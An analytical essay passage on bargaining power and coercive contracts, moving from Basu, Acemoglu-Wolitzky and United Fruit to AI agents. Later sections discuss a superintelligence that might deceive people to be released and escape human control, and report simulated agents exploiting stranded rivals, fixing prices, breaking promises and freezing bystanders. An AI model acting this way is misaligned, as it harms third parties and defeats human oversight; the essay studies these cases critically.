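Economists usually hold that a government should not stop a contract that adults sign voluntarily and that harms nobody else. In *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, Basu (2007) accepts this as a default but argues that it can fail even when no single contract harms an outsider. One of his examples is the yellow-dog contract, in which a worker gives up the right to join a trade union to get a job. American firms commonly required such contracts until Congress outlawed them in 1932.

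Suppose each of a hundred workers can sign an agreement in return for 10 more units of pay a year. Each signature weakens the union slightly, which costs every other worker 0.2 units a year, and nobody notices a change smaller than 1.

| Workers who sign | Change for each signer | Change for each worker who doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −0.2 |
| 30 | +4.2 | −6 |
| 60 | −1.8 | −12 |
| 100 | −9.8 | (nobody left) |

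A worker who signs gains 10 whatever the others do, and harms each of the others too little for them to notice. So all hundred sign, and all end up worse off than if nobody had.

Basu points out that indifference isn't always transitive, although economists normally assume it is. Most people can't tell a cup of coffee with one grain of sugar from a cup with two, or two from three, but they can tell none from a spoonful. Similarly, a worker can be indifferent to each signature and still mind a great deal about all of them together. Basu also gives a version with infinitely many workers, who suffer only if infinitely many of them sign. One more signature never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so no single contract in that version affects anyone else.

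The version with a hundred workers depends on ignoring losses that people don't notice. Added up, each signature takes a total of 19.8 units from the other workers and gives the signer 10, so it is an ordinary externality spread across many people. A measure of optionality works better here than a measure of felt welfare, because what workers are able to do doesn't depend on what they notice. But the measure has to include all hundred workers, because if we apply it to one employer and one worker at a time, both may seem to gain from every contract.

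Basu's reason for banning such contracts is the harm to workers who refuse to sign them, rather than to those who sign. Workers who strongly object to giving up their union rights find that the remaining jobs have got worse. He admits that he has shown only that this can happen, and that someone would have to check each kind of contract in a realistic model. He also rejects the simpler argument that courts should cancel contracts between unequal parties. If they did, the rich would stop signing contracts with the poor, who would then find it harder to get loans.

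A rule that binds everyone can sometimes help weaker parties when a single refusal can't. Basu's example is child labour. A poor household that keeps its child at home loses income, and adult wages don't change. If a ban keeps all children at home, employers have to compete for adults, and wages may rise enough that families no longer need the children's pay. A rule against low offers can work similarly. Where many stranded people compete for a few traders, anyone who holds out for an x of 40 loses the work to someone who will take 2. If none of them could accept less than 40, the traders would still gain 40 from each deal, so they would have a reason to pay.

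A stronger party can also create this kind of problem deliberately. Neeman (1999) argues in *The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem* that one party can manipulate a large group by offering its members contracts that encourage free-riding, and gives this as a reason to prohibit contracts that exclude competitors. For example, suppose ten stranded people live near one trader, and a rival would come and pay each of them 40 units if at least five were free to deal with it. The first trader offers each person 3 units for a promise to deal with nobody else. Anyone who expects the others to sign will accept, because a single refusal won't bring the rival. If all ten sign, the trader has spent 30 units to keep them dependent on it. The factory owners in blackstampede's post seek the same result by buying up rival employers.

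### How coercion spreads between employers

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, give a mathematical account of why an employer would pay to worsen a worker's alternatives. Their model has three steps:

1. The employer buys an amount of coercion, g, and offers a contract with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails.
2. The worker accepts or refuses. A worker who refuses gets the outside option minus g.
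3. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work, which determines a, the probability of success.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky call coercion "guns", a term that covers anything that makes a worker worse off for refusing, including guards, confiscated identity papers and a court that favours employers.

The employer offers just enough to stop the worker refusing, so the worker ends up with the outside option minus g. One more unit of coercion lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. Since the employer pays that wage only when the work succeeds, the expected saving is a. The employer therefore keeps buying coercion until

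cost of one more unit of coercion = a

An extra unit of coercion saves an employer 0.5 units in wages if the work succeeds half the time, and 0.9 units if it succeeds nine times in ten. Because work is more likely to succeed when workers try harder, coercion is worth more to employers who want more effort.

Employers therefore use more coercion on workers who have worse alternatives, even though desperate workers might seem to need fewer threats. Because these workers will accept less, it is cheaper to get a lot of effort out of them, and the more effort an employer wants, the more it saves by coercion. So a better outside option helps a worker both directly and by reducing coercion. If the option improves by 10 units and the employer responds with 2 units less coercion, the worker gains 12.

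Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker, even though the worker produces more. Each unit takes 1 from the worker but saves the employer only a, which is less than 1, and the employer has to pay for the coercion as well. By contrast, a low offer in the running example only moves units from one party to the other.

One employer's coercion also affects other employers' workers. Suppose that a worker who escapes runs into another coercive employer with probability γ, and otherwise finds a free job worth w. If all these employers use the same amount of coercion, G, then

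outside option = γ × (outside option − G) + (1 − γ) × w

which simplifies to

outside option = w − G × γ/(1 − γ)

With a free job worth 50 and G fixed at 10, this gives:

| Chance of meeting another coercive employer | Outside option | What the worker ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, the worker's own employer uses no more coercion than in the first, but the worker ends up with 40 units less because of what the other employers do. Nobody charges employers for the harm they do to each other's workers. The real difference would be larger, since employers use more coercion when workers have worse outside options.

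In the model, the sale of a slave from one owner to another is a clear case of two parties gaining at a third's expense. Both owners gain, or they wouldn't trade. But the buyer can usually get more out of the slave's work than the seller could, so the buyer wants more effort and uses more coercion, and the slave is worse off. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that total welfare can fall as well. If we counted only the two owners' options, we would approve of every such sale.

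The same incentives affect investment. Workers gain by learning skills useful elsewhere, but becoming more productive in their present job can hurt them because it attracts more coercion. An employer invests only in things that raise the worker's output by more than they raise the worker's outside option. In the running example, suppose that treatment and fuel each cost 30 units and a doctor can come to the weaker party. Treatment would make the weaker party's work more valuable, while fuel would let it leave. A selfish stronger party might therefore pay an x of 10, which is enough for the treatment, but not want to pay for the fuel.

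It is doubtful how far this applies to ordinary low-paid work, because Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that each employer already has its worker and doesn't compete with others to attract one. That assumption fits serfdom, slavery and forced labour today much better than it fits the Ethiopian factories where three quarters of new workers quit within a year.

Even where force is common, a shortage of workers can increase or reduce coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, which makes their effort more valuable and leads employers to use more coercion. It also raises wages in free jobs, which reduces coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest these opposing effects might explain why coercion declined in western Europe after the Black Death but grew in eastern Europe when the population fell there. The east had fewer and weaker cities for serfs to escape to, and demand for its crops was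 strong in western Europe.

### The United Fruit Company in Costa Rica

Blackstampede predicted that a company that comes to an area for cheap labour will try to keep it poor. The United Fruit Company seems a likely example, since it was one of the largest multinationals of the twentieth century and held a large land concession in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984.

*Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022) tests the concession's effects by comparing places just inside it with places just outside it, using census data from 1973 to 2011. This method, a geographic regression discontinuity design, works if the land on both sides of the boundary was otherwise similar, so the study relies on land whose assignment to the company was unrelated to the outcomes measured.

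They found that people inside the line had higher living standards, and that the effect persisted. A working-paper version of *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* estimates that households in the company's areas were 29 per cent less likely to be poor. Company documents suggest this was because the company spent heavily on local schools and health care, as managers worried about attracting and keeping enough workers.

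Méndez and Van Patten found that the company invested more when workers could move more easily, so the result doesn't show that powerful employers are generally good for poor regions. Ramondo (2020), discussing *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* at a conference, summarized their finding as showing that workers' mobility and attractive outside options offset the company's power over wages. In a research brief on the same work, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten add that where workers can't easily move, a foreign company can harm both the local area and the whole country.

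This agrees with the main point of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, that workers do better when they have somewhere else to go. It also suggests a limit to blackstampede's prediction. An employer has a reason to keep an area poor if its workers are trapped there, but it may have to make the area worth living in if they can leave.

The comparison can't detect anything the company did to wages or politics throughout Costa Rica, because that would have affected both sides of the line. It also doesn't show whether several smaller employers would have done better than one large one. And higher living standards don't necessarily bring a stronger bargaining position. People can take their schooling to another job, but a company hospital helps them only while they live near it.

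### A second round in the running example

Suppose the two parties can trade again a year later, when the weaker party's work will again produce a surplus of 80. The only clinic is in the next settlement, so the weaker party must leave to get treated. Other traders there would pay 50 units for its work. In the second year, the stronger party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

| | x = 2 in the first year | x = 40 in the first year |
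|---|---|---|
| Weaker party's position after the first year | 22 units, ill and stranded | 0 units, healthy and free to move |
| What it can earn elsewhere | 0 | 50 |
| Stronger party's offer in the second year | 2 | 51 |
| Weaker party's position after the second year | 24 units, ill and stranded | 51 units, healthy and free to move |
| Stronger party's total gain | 78 + 78 = 156 | 40 + 29 = 69 |

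At 2 units a year, the weaker party would need twenty years to save enough to leave, assuming it spends nothing on food. If x is 40, it spends everything it has on treatment and fuel, so it starts the second year with fewer units than before but gets far better terms.

The first payment changes the second deal even if the parties share fairly. With linear utility, the weaker party gets 40 units in the second year under Nash's rule if it is still stranded. If it could earn 50 elsewhere, it gets 50 plus half of the remaining surplus of 30, or 65.

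If x is 40 instead of 2, the stronger party loses 38 units in the first year and another 49 in the second. More than half of this loss comes from the weaker party's new ability to refuse. A selfish stronger party would therefore lose more by sharing than the single-round example indicated.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) examines this problem in international politics. A state that gains territory, for example, may be in a stronger position the next time it bargains. The state that gives up the territory might accept the loss but fear what the other side will demand afterwards. The other side can promise to ask for nothing more, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and have used it to explain why states fight even when both would prefer a settlement.

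A small change to the running example shows how the same problem can stop a deal that would help both parties. Suppose the weaker party's work is worth 150 units a year to the stronger party once the weaker party is healthy, and other traders would then pay 120 for it. The parties could agree on pay of 40 units this year and 10 next year. The stronger party would gain 40 + 140 = 180, more than 156, and the weaker party would get its treatment. But next year the weaker party could earn 120 elsewhere, so it would have little reason to work for 10. The stronger party would have to offer 121 to keep it, and would gain only 40 + 29 = 69. The stronger party expects this, so it offers 2 and the weaker party stays ill.

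One remedy would be a binding contract to work for the stronger party next year, but this would take away the weaker party's newly gained freedom to leave. (Basu notes that John Stuart Mill, who generally supported freedom of contract, was troubled by people who would sell themselves into slavery for a steady supply of food.) A loan is less restrictive. The stronger party could pay 40 now on condition that the weaker party repays 90 next year, wherever it works. The stronger party would then gain 40 + 29 + 90 = 159, slightly more than it gets by keeping the other party stranded. The weaker party would end up healthy and free, with 121 − 90 = 31 units.

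This is much better for the weaker party than 24 units and an untreated illness, but the terms are harsh. It repays 90 units for an advance that is 38 units larger than the 2 it would otherwise have got. Most of the difference compensates the stronger party for losing its hold over someone who had nowhere else to go. That compensation resembles the tribute that Gauthier thought it irrational to keep paying. The loan looks like a fair exchange if the baseline already includes that hold.

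The weaker party's bargaining power could grow gradually, without any single payment greatly weakening the stronger party's position, if each extra unit slightly improved the weaker party's outside option. In the running example, that option doesn't improve until the weaker party has 60 units, and then it improves all at once. Small payments therefore leave the stronger party's bargaining power intact until the last one, so the stronger party has a reason to stop paying when the weaker party has 59.

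### Gains for two at a third party's expense

Trade can harm an outsider even if both parties do well in every round. Suppose a neighbour has 40 units. The parties can use a clean method that produces a surplus of 80, or a dirty one that produces 100 but destroys 30 of the neighbour's units. If they split the surplus equally, each gains 40 from the clean method and 50 from the dirty one, so both prefer the dirty one.

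Criteria that count only the two parties agree with them. If we give the weaker party the whole surplus, as most levels criteria recommend, Heitzig and Potham's aggregate P at ξ = 1 gives these values:

| Whom P counts | Clean method | Dirty method |
|---|---|---|
| The two trading parties | 6.49 | 6.73 |
| The two parties and the neighbour | 4.79 | 3.19 |

The ranking reverses when we include the neighbour. A criterion that protected the weaker party more wouldn't help the neighbour, because the weaker party gets more from the dirty method.

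Similarly, bystanders could lose empowerment in Yang and colleagues' grid worlds, where the assistant served only the user. How often this happened depended on the assistant's abilities and training goal. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each level of ability and trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with it.

| What the assistant can do | Worlds where the bystander lost empowerment: assistant increases the user's empowerment | Same: assistant helps with the user's inferred goal |
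|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The ability to freeze the bystander made the largest difference between the two objectives. Whenever the bystander tried to move near the user, an assistant trained on the user's goal froze it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. Freezing was much less common under the empowerment objective. They attribute this to the estimate of the user's empowerment, which already assumed that the bystander moves at random and so gave the assistant less reason to stop it. A more capable assistant therefore isn't necessarily worse for other people, but a poor objective does more damage when the assistant has more ways to pursue it.

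The bystander lost control in other ways too. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box but never did, because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. This resembles a stronger party leaving someone stranded because it gains nothing by freeing them.

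These percentages don't estimate how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The grids were only five squares by five, and the generating procedure placed boxes next to the user, which gave the assistant plenty to rearrange. The percentages also include any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, compared with an assistant that acts at random. If training had no systematic effect on the bystander, chance differences might produce a fall in about half the worlds. The rates between 43 and 61 per cent are therefore weak evidence of harm by themselves, but the 96 per cent rate is hard to explain by chance.

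Yang and colleagues also tried the simplest remedy, training an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on another 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that increased only the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders reached their goals more often, but users reached theirs less often. This result supports counting everyone affected, though doing so may leave the user worse off than with an assistant that serves only the user.

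### What games with externalities add

In Montero's model, from the only paper the LessWrong commenter cited, what a coalition can achieve may also depend on how everyone else has grouped together, whereas in most models it depends only on the coalition's own members.

Suppose three traders get 10 units each on their own. If two of them join up, the pair gets 30 units in total and the third trader falls to 2. If all three join, they get 36 units together, 4 more than when the third is left out. If they split those 4 units equally, the third trader gets about 3.3, which is more than 2 but only a third of the 10 units it had at the start. Including an outsider in the bargain therefore doesn't protect it if the others can first threaten to leave it out.

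This way of describing a game would help state the commenter's idea precisely, because it records how each deal affects people outside it. But it doesn't provide the measure of options or the rule for sharing the gains that the idea also needs.

### Counting everyone affected

The obvious fix is to include everyone the trade affects. Heitzig and Potham already do this for humans, since P is a sum over all the people in the system's model of the world. Their method requires information about how each person's actions change the world and how that person would behave for every goal they might have. Calculating one person's chances also requires averaging over everyone else's possible goals.

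Heitzig and Potham hope to reduce this burden by drawing a general list of human goals from large language models, so that the system needs no data on what a particular person might want. This would help with the list of goals, but the system would still need a list of the people affected. Yang and colleagues warn that even adding up the empowerment of a few bystanders may require unrealistic knowledge of what each can do. A trader dealing with one stranded person would have to estimate the effects on neighbours, rival traders and other people looking for work, and repeat this for later years.

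It would also have to choose how much weight to give each person. Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight, but say no choice of weights is objectively correct. P gives more weight to people with fewer options, which often favours the weaker party in a trade. In a large enough group, though, many small gains to others can outweigh one person's loss of their last remaining choice, as the earlier section on P showed.

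Basu's argument raises a different difficulty. Counting more people when judging a single contract isn't always enough. In his infinite version, each contract leaves everyone else unaffected, so a trader could count every person in the world and still approve each contract. The trader would have to ask what would happen if everybody in its position used the same rule. That is a reasonable question for a government, or for a company that will run thousands of copies of one AI system, but it is less clear that the answer should bind a single trader whose choice won't change what the others do.

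Finally, an extended criterion has to distinguish harm from ordinary competition. If a second trader arrives and offers the weaker party 60 units, the first trader loses a profitable deal. Since the first trader is rich, this loss has very little weight in P. But suppose there are two stranded people with 20 units each, and a trader has work for only one of them. Only the person who gets the work can leave. We could say that the trade has taken an option from the second person, because without a competitor they would have got the work, or that it has taken nothing from them, because without the trade they would still have had 20 units and no way out. Including the second person in the sum doesn't settle which comparison to use, so every person added to the criterion needs a baseline too.

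## Whether stronger agents share, and why they might

A rule for dividing gains has no effect unless the stronger party follows it. Some employers might follow one out of conscience, and engineers might build an AI system to follow one. But many stronger parties care mainly about their own gains, so they will share only if they benefit from it. Economists know of several ways sharing can benefit the stronger party, and each depends on that party having something to lose if it takes too much.

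### Repeated dealing, competition and commitments

Suppose the two parties in the running example can trade every year, and the weaker party will take its work elsewhere for good after one bad deal. The stronger party then earns 78 units once if it pays x = 2, but 40 units every year if it pays x = 40. Paying 40 is better even if the stronger party values each year's gain only half as much as the previous year's, because 40 + 20 + 10 + ... = 80.

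Repeated dealing protects the weaker party only if that party can leave. In the two-year example in the previous section, the stronger party gained more than twice as much by keeping the weaker party stranded as by sharing. Repeated dealing therefore gives much more protection to people who already have somewhere else to go.

Reputation can protect stranded people too, if others are watching. Offering 2 instead of 40 saves the stronger party 38 units. If one onlooker hears about it and refuses a later trade worth 40 to the stronger party, the low offer has left that party 2 units worse off. But this deterrent only works if onlookers learn the terms, care about them, and recognise the stronger party when they meet it. Recognition may be difficult with AI agents. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, note that people can start and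 stop such agents at will, so the agents may not have a stable reputation.

Competition for partners bids x up even if no one remembers anything. But it fails when the traders agree not to compete, which is easier when there are few of them.

A stronger party can also gain by limiting its own future choices. Suppose the weaker party could spend 10 units on tools that would raise next year's surplus from 80 to 120. It won't buy them if it expects the stronger party to take all of the extra 40. If the stronger party binds itself to leave the weaker party half of the extra, the weaker party gains 10 after paying for the tools and the stronger party gains 20. This works only if the weaker party believes that the stronger one can't go back on its word.

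### A lasting stake in the weaker party's output

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to an extremely unequal trade. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

At first, governments can punish the AI for stealing. It trades rather than steals as long as the threat of punishment is believable, which requires that people lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it.

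Next, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals and people can move to their territory. After that, people can't move either, but the AI expects to live alongside them for a long time. In both cases it has to choose between taking everything now and taking less every year. Let S be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, and s what it gets in each later year, once people have fled or stopped producing much. Let T be what it gets every year by taking less. If the AI values a gain next year at δ times the same gain now, it holds back when

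δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, s is 20 and T is 60, the AI holds back when δ is at least one half. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan. The political economist Mancur Olson had used similar reasoning to explain why a secure autocrat taxes his subjects instead of robbing them of everything.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance, and it will if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth more to it than leaving people alone. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and the AI is short-sighted.

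Even if Thompson is right, the AI's behavior would be far from sharing. In the two middle cases it never trades, because taking a moderate amount is always better for it than paying. In the running example, x would be negative. Thompson also accepts that the reasoning applies to slavery. A patient slave owner would provide food, health care and education if these raised output by enough, but the slaves would still have hardly any choices. A lasting stake in what people produce is therefore only a weak reason to preserve their options. The same incentive leads the employer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model to invest in its workers' output but not in their ability to leave.

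Thompson suggests that the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax or a cap on its share, so that people would produce more. But if nobody can punish the AI, nobody can enforce that commitment. People would have to rely on the AI's continuing interest in keeping it, or on some feature of its design that it could not change.

### Why these reasons may fail against a much stronger AI

Thompson's formula assumes the AI does badly after it has taken everything. But suppose it can replace people with machines that yield 70 units a year. Then s is 70, which is more than the 60 it gets by holding back, so taking everything is better however patient the AI is. Patience can make things worse for people, because a patient AI is more willing to invest in the machines.

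Comparative advantage partly explains why a stronger agent might share. Even if an AI could mine zinc better than people, it might have more valuable uses for its time and leave the mining to them. This gives the AI a reason to trade with people instead of ignoring them, but not a reason to leave them the land and energy they live on if its machines could get more out of those than people do. Paying people in advance has a similar weakness, because an AI that can force them to work doesn't need to pay them.

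Some people hope instead that decision theory would give a stronger agent a reason to share. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should consider how other agents' decisions depend on its own way of deciding. Two agents who know they both follow such a theory may cooperate in a single encounter, even though each could gain by cheating. On this view, a superintelligence might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies in return for being set free.

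Critics in AI safety accept the theories but reject this conclusion. They argue that such an agent would keep a bargain only if the other side's decision depended on whether it would. Suppose an AI promises people half of everything if they release it. Once released, it gets half if it keeps the promise and everything if it doesn't. Being honest is therefore worthwhile only if people are at least twice as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one. If people can't tell the two apart, the AI does better by cheating.

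A smaller promise is easier to keep. If the AI offers 1 per cent, people need to be only about 1 per cent more likely to release it when it is honest. The critics reply that a superintelligence could look back at how people decided to release it and see that they had checked the wrong things. It would then know that honesty had gained it nothing, and that it could make many more paperclips by keeping even one more star. They add that people who understood an AI well enough to verify its promises could probably build one that wanted to help them, and so wouldn't need the bargain. They also expect a much stronger AI to break out of human control without bargaining.

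The critics are right that an AI with no concern for people needs some reason to keep a promise once it has been released. The rest of their case depends on the size of the power gap. A small share for humanity would be more plausible if people could inspect the AI reliably, or if it wanted only a limited amount. Thompson's arrangement of payment in advance also avoids the need to trust the AI, but only while people have something it can neither take nor make.

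Bargains look more promising with AI systems that people can still control. For example, developers could offer a system something it wants for pointing out sabotage in its earlier work, then check the evidence and hand over the reward immediately. Neither side would have to trust the other for long. But the developers need the authority to make such an offer, and people are the stronger party in this trade.

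### Agents with better negotiating skill

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers have studied bargaining between AI agents of unequal strength. In this research, "stronger" can mean having a better outside option, having the skill to get better terms from the same position, or controlling the rules, for example by making the final offer or deciding last. The stronger party in the running example has a better outside option. It also controls the rules when it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but it needs no special skill.

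The clearest test of skill is in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). The company set up a market for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then bargained for them over real belongings without consulting them further.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. Participants didn't know this. Only one of the markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods afterwards.

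Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the markets and estimated that an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each figure is around an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same buyer and seller traded the same broken folding bike for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Some of the price difference might come from Opus agents finding better opportunities rather than bargaining better.

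The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice that they got worse deals. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages may hide some dissatisfaction, because complaints in opposite directions cancel out, but there was little sign of it in the rankings either. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people can't tell that they got a bad deal, a stronger agent is unlikely to damage its reputation by giving them one.

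Prices are also a poor measure of options. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. This was an ordinary purchase in the price data, but it added almost nothing to what he could do. The experiments on unequal AI agents described here all measured prices, profits or points, not options.

A more capable agent doesn't always win when the agents come from different companies. Liang and Xu (*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2-generation models. A buyer who knew how much demand to expect bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not.

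When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got on average 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. A model's provider predicted the division better than its capability rank did. When models from different companies bargained, the most capable Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the surplus as a seller, less than either rival's top model.

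Liang and Xu compared models from one company and, like Anthropic, found that the stronger model got more. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent of the surplus, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. Skill therefore helps a model get a larger share, but its habits as a buyer or seller can matter more.

Weaker models also made the more serious mistake of accepting contracts that lost money for one side. The least capable group did so in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the top group. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model, made no loss-making deals in 192 simulated trading scenarios in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), although it walked away from a third of them. Someone with a weak agent may therefore end up worse off than with no deal, and can't rely on the stronger party's restraint to prevent this.

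Patience had the largest influence on the division, ahead of company and capability. Liang and Xu's instructions told both agents how patient each side was, and these settings explained 90 per cent of the variation in the division that the experiment could account for. This fits Rubinstein's model, in which the party that can wait gets more. It also suggests a way to help weaker parties, since an agent doesn't feel its owner's urgency and can bargain as though it had plenty of time. But the other side has to believe that the agent can wait, and any real delay would still hurt the owner.

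Newer models still differ in bargaining skill. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year and bargained with suppliers. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 captured 81 per cent of the range between the worst and best possible prices, while Kimi K2.6 captured 60 per cent. The choice of model affected the results more than the supplier's behaviour did. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that deals between AI agents in consumer markets could consistently favour one side unless some mechanism mediated them.

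### Agents with better outside options

Older and smaller models often failed to use a better outside option. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had each of four OpenAI models negotiate a house price with a copy of itself. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People given the same task typically settled in the middle, at $230,000, when neither side had an advantage.

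The researchers then told the models that one side had a good or a bad alternative and little or a lot of time pressure. A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one. These were the median prices when the models also had details of the house and its neighbourhood:

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
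| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

Three of the models got the same price whether their position was stronger or weaker, and the fourth did better when its position was weaker. GPT-4o-mini gave the buyer everything and GPT-4.1-nano gave the seller everything, whichever side was stronger, so this isn't generosity. Shah and colleagues did not run the unequal scenarios with people, so we can't say how much better people would have done.

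Wyse and colleagues built the difference in outside options into a game. Two players cross a small board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the far corner earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, while a player who doesn't reach it scores nothing. On 40 of the boards, the red player can finish without help, but the blue player needs at least one red chip.

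A player who takes the shortest route without giving away any chips ends with 70 points, so helping the blue player finish can create a gain of up to 70 points. The red player could ask for a large part of this gain in return.

GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models each played against copies of themselves. The players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing forced them to keep their promises. Across all kinds of board, they broke an average of 32 per cent of these promises when payment was due. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller Qwen model. On the 40 unequal boards, no game ended with both players better off than they could have been alone.

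Enforceable contracts mainly helped the weaker player, blue. When the players could agree in advance on which squares to pay for, and a program carried out the agreement, blue's average score rose by 68 per cent, while red's didn't change significantly. This is close to a levels criterion's answer of x = 80, because nearly all of the extra gain went to the player who had nothing without a deal. Of these experiments, this one also comes closest to measuring options, since the extra points came largely from being able to reach a goal that was previously inaccessible.

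The stronger player had no particular reason to agree to such contracts. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to work out contracts that would have let the stronger player profit, and fell back on balanced ones. Similarly, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could usually say what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to plan their offers over several turns. If the stronger player shares because it lacks skill, its restraint may not last as models improve.

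Some evidence suggests that agents treat very unequal partners differently. In the market game of *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that valued the outcome only slightly differently behaved alike and held back from selfish moves. When the difference was large, each agent switched abruptly to whatever served it best. The optionality proposal is about very unequal parties, so cooperation between near equals is only weak evidence that agents would naturally follow its rule.

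More capable models have also exploited a rival's lack of alternatives. The company Andon Labs tests AI agents in simulated businesses, including one where models run competing vending machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sold snacks to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. According to Claude World, an unofficial site, the buyer was GPT-5.2, which had run out of stock, and the markup was between 22 and 75 per cent.

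Some models went further and tried to make a rival dependent on them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 did not do this, though it still fixed prices with competitors. The behaviour returned in a later model, Claude Fable 5, which planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that relied on it for stock (Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*).

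This is the strategy that blackstampede expected of factory owners. We would miss it if we measured only price, because a supplier could start with low prices and raise them once the customer had no alternative. These cases are individual episodes from simulations that reward profit, so we can't tell from them how often agents would behave this way in other settings.

Weaker agents don't always accept bad terms. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, language models, like people, tended to reject low take-it-or-leave-it offers, but stopped when told to act as purely rational maximisers. A person might therefore do better with an agent that has some sense of fairness, provided the other side knows this before making its offer. Otherwise, the agent may turn down an offer that would have paid for treatment.

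### Agents that control the rules

Agents that make poor use of their outside options can still gain from controlling the rules. In another version of the board game, Wyse and colleagues let the players negotiate transfers of up to 20 points, which each would hand over on reaching the goal. On the unequal boards, red players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands came out 7.4 points ahead on average. The contracts were often very one-sided, and in 39 per cent of cases only one player received anything from the other.

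This may be because points are easier to bargain over than routes across a board. A player knows exactly what 10 points are worth, but a promise to pay for a square is valuable only if the square opens a better path. The form of a contract may therefore affect how much the weaker AI agent gets, even when both agents' alternatives stay the same.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent much more control. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round they take money from it, and whatever remains doubles, up to a limit of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is permanently lost. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind.

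Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, all four agents are equal and each may take up to $30. In the second, a "boss" has the same limit but sees what the others have taken before it chooses. In the third, a "king" also chooses last and may take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king also announces how much is in the pool before the others choose, and can lie about the amount.

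Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash. The share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than in the equal version, 72.7 per cent lower with a king, and 87.3 per cent lower with a king that could lie. The average fall was 64.9 per cent.

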